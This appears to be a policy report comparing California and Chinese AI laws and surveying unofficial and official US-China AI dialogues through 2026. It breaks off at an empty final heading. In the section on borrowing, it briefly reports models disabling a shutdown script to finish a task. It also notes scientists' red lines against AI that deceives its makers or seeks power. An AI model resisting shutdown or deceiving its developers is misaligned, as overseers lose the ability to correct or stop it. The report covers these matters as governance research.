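A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and China's measures on AI companions both exclude ordinary work assistants. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) stresses that the Chinese measures are much narrower than China's general rules on generative AI.

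| | California, SB 243 | China's 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Danger of suicide or self-harm | Maintain and publish a protocol; refer the user to a crisis service | Intervene, and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Children | For users known to be minors: say that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexual content | Different modes for different ages; parental consent under 14; no virtual partners or relatives for minors |
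| Penalty | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where people come to harm |

The Chinese fines are small. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* puts the maximum at about $28,000. But Chinese regulators have other ways to press a company that needs their permission to operate. California's law relies on lawsuits by the families of injured users, whose lawyers can add up thousands of violations. From July 2027, it also requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

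California allows a company to offer a 16-year-old an AI girlfriend if it follows the rules on reminders and sexual content, whereas China prohibits this. California's strictest duties also apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives careless companies a reason not to ask users' ages.

SB 243 protects consumers, especially children. The Chinese measures also protect children, but Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) lists national security among their official aims. The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* reported that the draft banned content that spreads rumours or endangers national security. A ban on rumours lets officials police what companion chatbots tell adults about politics, a power that SB 243 does not give Californian officials.

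### Washington's attempts to override state laws

Unlike China's AI laws, California's could be overridden by the national government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, and the ban's supporters failed to put a similar measure into that year's defence bill.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at what the online AI Governance Handbook calls "state-law obstruction of federal AI policy". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order called for a proposal to Congress for a national law that would override state AI laws but leave child safety laws alone,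 so SB 243 looks less likely to be overridden than SB 53.

The federal government would like to override California's AI rules, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. California's statutes stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. The federal invitation of June 2026 to share models before release is voluntary, so it does not qualify. SB 53 also overrides any frontier AI rules that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.

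Supporters of state laws point out that Washington has little to put in their place. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California as filling a gap left by a stalled federal debate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts ask why the United States expects to lead the conversation on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework.

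### Where the similarities came from

Convergence explains most of the likeness. Borrowing explains some of it, and there is no good evidence of coordination.

The timing makes it unlikely that California and China coordinated their rules. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, noted in *Foreign Policy* that the US and Chinese governments held no formal AI talks in the two years after May 2024. SB 53, SB 243 and the Chinese rules on labels, incidents and companions all date from that period. California also has no known AI agreement with China, and none of these rules depends on what the other side does. TC260's 2026 framework calls for countries to align their rules and standards, but so far that is only a proposal.

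SB 53's origins in California are well documented. Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* shows that SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's compulsory shutdown mechanisms and lengthened the normal reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. Three American advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. Its drafters also borrowed from the companies they were regulating, by making the leading AI companies' voluntary safety plans a legal duty.

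China's clearest acknowledgment of borrowing from abroad concerns incident reports. Its regulator said it had drawn on international practice and named the United States, the European Union, Australia and India. It was referring to ordinary cybersecurity law and could not have meant SB 53, which Newsom signed 18 days after the regulator issued its measures. China still chose its own deadlines for reporting incidents.

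The labelling rules give more reason to suspect copying, because China published its draft on 14 September 2024 and Newsom signed SB 942 five days later. Both provide for visible and hidden marks. But China had already required both kinds in rules on deepfakes that took effect in January 2023, a year before California's bill appeared. Californian lawmakers also had a source at home for the same idea, since American technology and media companies had been developing hidden records of a file's origin since about 2021.

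China had its best chance to copy American rules with companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025, China's draft came out in December, and California's law took effect in January, as William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI* recounts. Both American laws set reminders at three hours, but the Chinese draft proposed two, and China had already spent years limiting the time that children spend on video games. Chinese officials also had domestic cases to worry about. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* describes a Chinese teenager who harmed herself under a chatbot's influence. The mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself after growing attached to a chatbot campaigned for California's law, SB 243. Many young people in both countries turn to AI. More than 20 percent of minors in a Chinese survey tended to rely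 on it instead of thinking for themselves, and nearly one in five young Americans had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, according to Just Security.

Lawmakers on both sides also weakened their rules in similar ways. Late amendments to SB 243 dropped the three-hour reminders for adults and replaced outside audits with self-reporting. According to a legislative analysis, the bill lost some supporters as a result. The final Chinese measures dropped a requirement that a person take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. Companies in both places would have found these duties expensive, which each government could see without the other's example.

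Chinese officials have probably borrowed more from American research than from American law. TC260's framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. It does not name a laboratory, but Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, had reported this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 in May 2025.

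## Unofficial dialogue: its forms, organisers and meetings

Since about 2018, some AI researchers in China and California have met privately with former officials and foreign-policy scholars to discuss the dangers of AI. For years these meetings were almost the only chance for Americans and Chinese to discuss the subject at length, because their governments held just one round of official AI talks before 2026.

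### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who attends and whom they speak for. *Track 1* means official talks between governments, where participants can make commitments. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September 2026 at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, a private bank. The meeting was still Track 1, whatever the venue, because each man spoke for his government.

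*Track 2* means unofficial talks among people who do not represent their governments, such as scholars and former officials. According to *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), participants may know ministers well as long as everyone understands that they are speaking for themselves. *Track 1.5* talks are also unofficial, but serving officials take part alongside private experts. The officials usually attend in a personal capacity, so they can listen and try out ideas without stating a position.

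R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, takes part in the Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he explained why governments tolerate such talks. He said the participants look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, while both governments keep "total deniability" about the result. He added that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies of every issue. He did not think Track 2 could ever offer more access than official talks, but he hoped it could offer better ideas.

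### Where the lines blur

Working for the state does not make somebody a government representative. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk rules that the United States had defined alone. The statement resembles a diplomat's, but Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), which summarises the article, says that such experts' views are not government policy. Fudan and the University of California, Berkeley, are both state universities, yet Cai and a Berkeley professor would both count as Track 2 participants in a dialogue.

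But the Chinese professor would probably have less freedom. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government, on average, and think this may limit what they can say. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons during the Cold War had similarly close ties. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay on a University of California, San Diego site, notes that Western researchers cannot easily tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving a personal view or the state's. This is a drawback in joint research, but it can make the professor a better guide to official thinking.

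Wei Kai's role is harder to classify. In 2025, Wei signed a joint scientific statement on AI deception as director of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body that the industry ministry oversees. Wei is not a ministry official, so this signature did not make the meeting Track 1.5. The Americans present could still reasonably assume that the ministry would hear what they said.

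Former American officials can be just as close to their old employers. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, belongs to a Track 2 group on military AI that met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports that the American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. This was still Track 2, because Shanahan could not commit the Pentagon to anything and the Pentagon could disown whatever he said. The same would be true of a former official who briefs the White House. But if the White House gave that person a message to deliver or terms to negotiate, the talks would become a back channel, which is secret official diplomacy.

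Participants use the labels loosely. Another former American official in the group told DefenseScoop about a tense moment when "a Chinese official", perhaps joking, proposed a 75 percent safety level for weapons and asked whether that meant one dead American. If he was a serving official, the meeting was Track 1.5 by the strict definition.

A company scientist who gives a talk at a public conference is not taking part in any of the three tracks, because a talk is a kind of publication and nobody is trying to reach an understanding. The same scientist might join a closed Track 2 dialogue during the same conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event, as a hub for such side meetings. Scientists who list their company or university when signing a joint statement do not commit that institution to it.

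A third government sometimes hosts the dialogue. Singapore organised scientific exchanges on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026, and the second led to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The document ranks research problems and does not record any position of the US or Chinese government, so the exchanges are closest to Track 2, despite their official host.

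### How a dialogue runs

Private foundations pay for much of this work. The Berggruen Institute, in Los Angeles, and Australia's Minderoo Foundation have funded the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to seek non-partisan funding, so that neither side suspects the other of paying for a particular conclusion. But China Focus observes that the main donors are committed to AI safety, while the analysts who shape Washington's China policy mostly get their funding elsewhere. The dialogues may therefore reflect the donors' concerns more than those of either government.

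Organisers then choose people who are likely to engage constructively. Guest and colleagues suggest adding participants from other countries, which makes the meeting feel less like a contest between two sides. They also weigh newcomers, who widen the network, against regulars, who come to trust one another. Heide has a stake in this advice, since he helped to organise one of the main dialogues. Because of this selection, agreement among forty people who all believe in dialogue is weak evidence of what their countries would accept.

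Most meetings limit what participants may disclose. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Some organisers also keep the guest list secret, which lets cautious people attend but makes the result less credible to outsiders. A compromise is to publish only some of the names.

Vocabulary is often the hardest part of these dialogues. Shanahan said the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing. The Americans said "system", while the Chinese used a word that translates as "platform". The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (the harm AI might do) and security (attacks on AI). A Chinese expert who agrees to cooperate on "AI safety" may therefore be thinking of data leaks, while a Californian is thinking of a model that escapes its developer's control.

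Exercises can move a discussion beyond general principles. The group that met in Thailand acted out incidents between two invented countries. In one, a weapon hit a plane and killed the pilot, and the country that owned the weapon blamed an error by its algorithm. The players soon saw that nobody would believe this unless the country could show how it had tested the weapon. The group had already worked on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and it then drafted standards for testing them and investigating accidents. According to the former official, this convinced the Chinese participants that they would have to discuss details.

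Not every dialogue produces a joint text. When one does, participants can sign a common statement, let the organisers publish a summary, or print each side's views next to each other. Drafting may continue long after the meeting. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) is dated October 2025 but mentions an agreement over TikTok that the governments reached after the delegates had left.

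After the meetings, participants tell officials what they learned. On the American side, this can be as informal as a former official having a beer with old colleagues. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumes that someone at every meeting is collecting information on the Americans, but does not mind because a report through Chinese intelligence would get the message to Beijing faster.

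### Visas, travel permits and the law

The venue determines which participants need visas. A Chinese scientist invited to a workshop in Berkeley would normally apply for a business visitor's visa, and American consulates can delay applicants in sensitive fields for security checks. The delegates to the National Committee's dialogue asked Washington to make conference visas easier to get for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors, and to stop refusing them without good reason. Organisers often avoid the problem by meeting in a third country. Guest and colleagues mention Singapore and Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both sides.

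Meeting in a third country still requires the Chinese participants to travel abroad, which can be difficult. Staff of Chinese state universities and institutes generally need their employer's approval for official trips abroad, and leading AI specialists at private companies now face travel restrictions too. An engineer from DeepSeek might therefore find it easier to attend a meeting in Shanghai than one in Geneva. If the meeting is in China, the Americans need visas, and any who still hold a US security clearance must report the trip in advance.

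American participants also worry about the Logan Act of 1799. The act prohibits US citizens from dealing with a foreign government or its agents, without US government authority, in order to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US measures. Violations carry up to three years in prison. An American who privately advised a Chinese minister on how to resist US chip controls would come much closer to violating the act than scholars who discuss model testing, whose conversations are far from what it prohibits. But prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the act, in 1803 and 1852, and neither led to a conviction.

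The political risk is more serious. Guest and colleagues warn that officials may see a dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy, and that critics may accuse participants of helping an adversary, which could damage careers and the cause of AI safety. Shanahan's group reduced this risk by talking to the Pentagon first.

Export rules affect what people may say. Under American law, an engineer who explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen has generally exported it to China, even if both are in Palo Alto. Presenting information at a conference open to anyone interested makes it public and therefore exempt, but sharing it in a closed, off-the-record meeting does not. A company scientist who accidentally reveals an unpublished detail therefore has less legal protection in a confidential dialogue than at an open conference. Partly for this reason, Guest and colleagues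 recommend that organisers ban technical specifics and keep to conceptual questions. They also fear that careless disclosures could help somebody build more powerful models.

The Entity List makes dialogue with some Chinese participants riskier. The US added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, to the list in 2025. Americans may still talk to them, but sharing technology with them requires a licence, even if the technology would not otherwise need one. People from both organisations signed joint scientific statements on AI risk in Beijing and Venice in 2024, but nobody from either signed the next one, in Shanghai in July 2025. The change of city and hosts could explain this just as well as the list could.

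### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Those statements came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the main channel that people from California helped create. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, founded it with the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Its organiser, the Safe AI Forum, started as a project of FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

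The group has met five times and issued a statement each time. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

| Meeting | Hosts or venue | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, a country house | Registration and outside audits of advanced models; procedures for shutting down unsafe ones; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
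| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, a hotel | "Red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself unaided, seeks power, deceives its makers, carries out cyberattacks or helps build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute | Agreements on emergencies; proof from developers that their models are safe; research on how to verify such claims |
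| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring; red lines that outsiders can verify; models designed to be safe from the start |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint efforts by states against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The scientists' first meeting is easy to confuse with an official one. They met at Ditchley Park two weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and published their statement just before the summit. The summit, which China attended at the start of November 2023, was Track 1 dialogue. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places the scientists at Bletchley too.

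The signatories' first demand was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that governments fund academic and non-profit safety work in at least the same proportion, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's centre at Berkeley. An outsider could check whether a company had met that target if it published sufficiently detailed accounts. "Seeking power" is much harder to measure, which the scientists acknowledged by asking in Venice for research on verification and in Shanghai for red lines that others could verify.

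The scientists' view of the danger also changed. In Beijing they wanted to prohibit AI systems that could carry out cyberattacks. In London, two years later, they expected that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of a state's hacking abilities, and they asked governments to protect critical infrastructure. In the London statement, they described this spread of hacking ability as a warning about biological misuse, which they expected to follow, and about loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

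IDAIS is mostly Track 2, but its scientists also meet officials. After agreeing on their text in Beijing, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers. They met officials again in Shanghai. In Venice, a group of policymakers joined them on the second day, and an executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the statement, but no serving American official did.

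Russell has signed all five statements. Other signatories with Californian ties include Dawn Song, also of Berkeley; Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI; and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, signed in Venice as president of the Carnegie Endowment. Later that month Newsom chose him to co-lead an expert group on frontier AI, whose report informed SB 53. Californian AI companies are less well represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, was the only employee of a leading American developer to sign any of the first four statements. Chinese developers were more broadly represented, with signatories from Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun.

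The Safe AI Forum also organises or joins smaller meetings. On 10 March 2026 its researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how each country regulates frontier AI and to discuss international coordination, according to China Focus. The same month Fynn Heide, the forum's chief executive, led a delegation to Tsinghua for a joint seminar on AI safety. Such meetings can go into more detail than a three-day meeting of thirty eminent people who have to write a declaration.

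### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is older, dating from October 2019, and focuses instead on AI in national security, especially in weapons. By China Focus's count, it has held twelve rounds with a total of nearly 40 experts. The Chinese partner is Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. California's role is mainly financial, through the Berggruen Institute.

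The two teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and remain under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so quietly, partly to give their governments the confidence to discuss the same questions directly.

The dialogue's most distinctive product is a glossary of AI terms, which the two institutions published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They collected the definitions that each government's own agencies had published and compared them to show where the meanings differ, but did not write shared definitions.

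China Focus calls the glossary more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terms, but this seems doubtful, since the American definitions of those first terms came from the US government. The glossary is more useful for showing where the two sides' definitions differ. A negotiator who knows that the other side defines an autonomous weapon more narrowly will not mistake a promise about such weapons for a broader one.

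Ryan Hass, who takes part for Brookings, said that progress over the seven years had been "very jagged". Some rounds seemed to achieve nothing, and then the talks would suddenly become more productive. Judging the dialogue by a single meeting could easily overstate or understate its progress.

### Dialogues on trade and wider relations

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, holds a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund. The eighth round took place in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, and Trump and Xi met in South Korea during the talks. The delegates were former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry.

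They recommended that the two governments agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They thought that making the two countries' methods of testing models compatible was more realistic in the near term than writing uniform standards. They also proposed that leading laboratories and AI safety experts hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI, which would continue regardless of the state of relations between the two countries. The American laboratories would be mostly Californian companies.

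Most of the document, however, concerns business. It proposes permits for chips that pose no security risk, a process for taking companies off control lists, and trials of Chinese robots in American factories. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor association and an executive from the chip-materials industry, who would gain from looser controls. The safety proposals may be sincere, but both governments would have to separate them from the business proposals.

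The China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, which started in 2023, is broader still. Its third meeting, in Beijing on 25 August 2026, had AI on the agenda alongside political trust and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). MLex's summary of a report by CCTV, China's state broadcaster, mentions Chinese government agencies and local authorities, but the only American participant it names is the Asia Society. The serving officials who make this a Track 1.5 meeting may therefore all have been Chinese. In that case, the Chinese government would have heard the discussion directly, while the US government would have relied on the Asia Society's account.

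The Carnegie Endowment holds its own meetings, but little about them is public. Scott Singer, a Carnegie scholar, convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the author's note to Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Carnegie also publishes work with Chinese partners. In March 2025 it issued a paper with Concordia AI and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative on whether AI safety is a global public good, something that benefits every country, whoever pays for it.

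### How many dialogues there are, and who is missing

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, two of them mainly about frontier safety. By comparison, China and the United States alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. Concordia evidently counted series, not individual meetings, since Brookings and Tsinghua had already held nine rounds of their dialogue. It also included dialogues with European countries, so fewer than eight may have involved Americans.

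Concordia AI published a new edition in July 2026 that reportedly counts 12 dialogues, though this figure is unconfirmed. Even if correct, it does not show that dialogue grew by half. If the new total also starts in 2022, it can only rise, because it still includes any series that has since stopped. The new edition may also cover more countries or define AI dialogue more loosely. The number of meetings held each year between Americans and Chinese would be a better measure of growth.

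In 2024 Concordia found that most dialogue participants were foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists and company representatives, and few specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity. IDAIS has brought in more scientists, but companies are still largely missing. Nobody from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Tencent signed any of its first four statements, though some of their staff may have attended. The National Committee's delegates saw the same gap and recommended bringing AI companies into future dialogues.

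California's government has no known role in any of these channels, even though it regulates many of the developers whose models the experts discuss. American analysts who favour all-out competition with China are also largely absent. According to China Focus, these analysts and the people who attend Track 2 dialogues work in largely separate professional circles, and it is mostly the analysts who brief congressional committees on AI.

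## Official US-China talks on AI since 2023

The American and Chinese governments first agreed to talk about AI at a presidential summit in California in November 2023. Experts at unofficial meetings can work out how the two countries might warn each other about a dangerous AI system, but only the governments can promise to do it. News reports tend to call any result of the official talks an "agreement", although the results differ greatly in what they require.

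### Meetings, channels, statements and commitments

A *meeting* can clear up misunderstandings, but it doesn't oblige anyone to meet again. A *standing channel* continues between meetings, because each side knows whom to contact and how. A *political statement* records what leaders believe or intend, and has no legal force. A *binding commitment* obliges a country under international law to do something specific. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union committed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war.

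| Event | What it was | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Political statement | A plan for official talks on AI |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Meeting | Two separate summaries |
| Lima, November 2024 | Political statement | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Political statement | A new plan for official talks on AI |
| New York, September 2026 | Meeting | An incident line, according to the Americans |
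| Washington, September 2026 | Standing channels, at least on paper | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Meeting | Differing accounts of what the leaders said about AI |

The two countries have made no known binding commitment on AI.

### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on 15 November 2023 that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. They also restored the high-level military contacts that China had broken off in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. California had no part in the talks, which took place at a country estate in Woodside, near Stanford, because San Francisco was hosting the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

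The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes it as a session for "setting up the table". The delegations issued no joint statement and announced no project. The Americans called the talks candid and constructive, and the Chinese called them in-depth, professional and constructive.

The two sides talked past each other partly because they had sent different kinds of people. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which specializes in relations with the United States, led China's delegation. The science ministry, the planning commission, the cyberspace regulator and the industry ministry supported it. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing wanted the dialogue chiefly to steady the overall relationship, as climate talks had once done. The White House's National Security Council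 and the State Department led the American delegation and brought officials who worked on AI safety and sensitive technology. The American side wanted to discuss how to manage particular risks.

Each side also raised a complaint that the other was not there to resolve. The Americans objected to the misuse of AI, including by China, probably meaning surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, especially the chip controls, which American officials had said beforehand were not negotiable. The delegations also disagreed about who should write international rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, while the Americans spoke more vaguely of building a global consensus.

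### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's report on the two countries' AI talks, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

The statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons was new mainly for China, because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. It rules out only a system that launches missiles on its own. An AI could still analyse radar signals, warn of an attack or rank the options put to a president. Under the statement, a leader with a few minutes to decide and little information beyond a machine's warning would still be in control. The two presidents did not define control or arrange any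 way to verify it.

According to Concordia AI, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, has proposed that other nuclear powers join the statement and that China and the United States work out more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

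Concordia AI treats the Lima statement as a product of the Geneva talks. The statement did come after the talks, but Geneva's published summaries do not show a link, and unofficial groups had been discussing the same principle for years.

### The two-year gap and Mythos

The two governments had agreed to hold a second round but had not done so when Biden left office in January 2025. The second Trump administration showed little interest at first, and its dealings with China over AI mostly concerned chips and computing power. The next round came more than 28 months after the one in Geneva.

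Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked which ones, he said the standard ones "that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). He sounded less sure in a Fox News interview, saying it was hard to put up guardrails while the two countries were competing.

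Four days after the visit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States had issued no similar statement when the Washington think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The paper describes the discussion of AI and chips as surprisingly muted, given that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had joined the trip at the last minute. Trump, in his interview, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed the agreement informally.

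Bessent's remarks are the best evidence that Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed security officials a month earlier, helped to change the American position. He told CNBC that Mythos was a "step function jump" in ability and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. In the same answer, he said the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep such models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals, terrorists and other groups outside government. Mythos had made that danger concrete, and both governments benefit from preventing it even if they distrust each other.

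Mythos had less influence on China's position. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for new official talks in January 2026, and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February, both before Anthropic announced the model. Mythos did give Chinese supporters of talks a new example. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy institute in Beijing, cited it as a sign of how fast AI was advancing.

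Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the governments were aiming for a date shortly before Xi's visit to the United States but had not yet set one.

### New York: AI on the trade agenda

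Bessent's meeting with He Lifeng in New York on 20 September was part of the eighth round of US-China trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the countries' "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism. Their first official AI dialogue of any kind had been in Geneva.

Trade negotiators had thus replaced the diplomats and security officials who had led in Geneva. Before the talks, Fudan University's centre for AI governance noted that the trade teams met more often and more reliably than other officials, but it expected AI talks led by them to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. A tariff dispute could now also interrupt work on safety. The negotiators had a few hours to cover AI, rare earths and other economic business, according to an Axios report relayed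 by the Chinese news site Guancha.

Before the meeting, Bessent told Axios that he wanted to avoid shared risks and keep the two countries' systems from splitting apart. He expected to discuss open-weight models as well as closed ones, which mattered because a pact covering only closed ones would have missed most of the leading Chinese models.

Afterwards, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a regular AI dialogue and that the two sides had agreed to discuss how to define serious dangers, such as AI agents that nobody can control, according to ETTV America's *美中官員先會面 貝森特:討論設立美中AI對話機制*. He told CNBC that they had also agreed on a hotline or "incident line", and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months (Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026)). The Chinese Commerce Ministry mentioned none of this in its statement four days after the meeting. Its spokesman,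 He Yadong, named Bessent and He Lifeng as the leaders of the AI dialogue and said that China would stay in close touch on follow-up work, according to the business site Wallstreetcn.

### Washington: two texts about one agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington led both governments to announce what the United States had proposed. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing did not immediately comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China confirmed the main points the next day.

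Both governments announced a dialogue on AI that would next meet in November and a channel for AI incidents. They also said they would speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, as CBS News reports.

The two governments gave the dialogue different names, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the leaders had chosen that term over "artificial intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said it would cover the technology's risks and benefits. The ministry did not adopt Trump's preferred term but said, when asked, that it "respects" it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

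Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, which would exclude most of the systems now causing incidents. Trump seems to mean all AI, since he ordered American agencies a few days later to use the new name for the whole field. American and Chinese officials could therefore disagree about whether a sentence about "SI models" covers an ordinary coding agent.

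### Did the November round take place?

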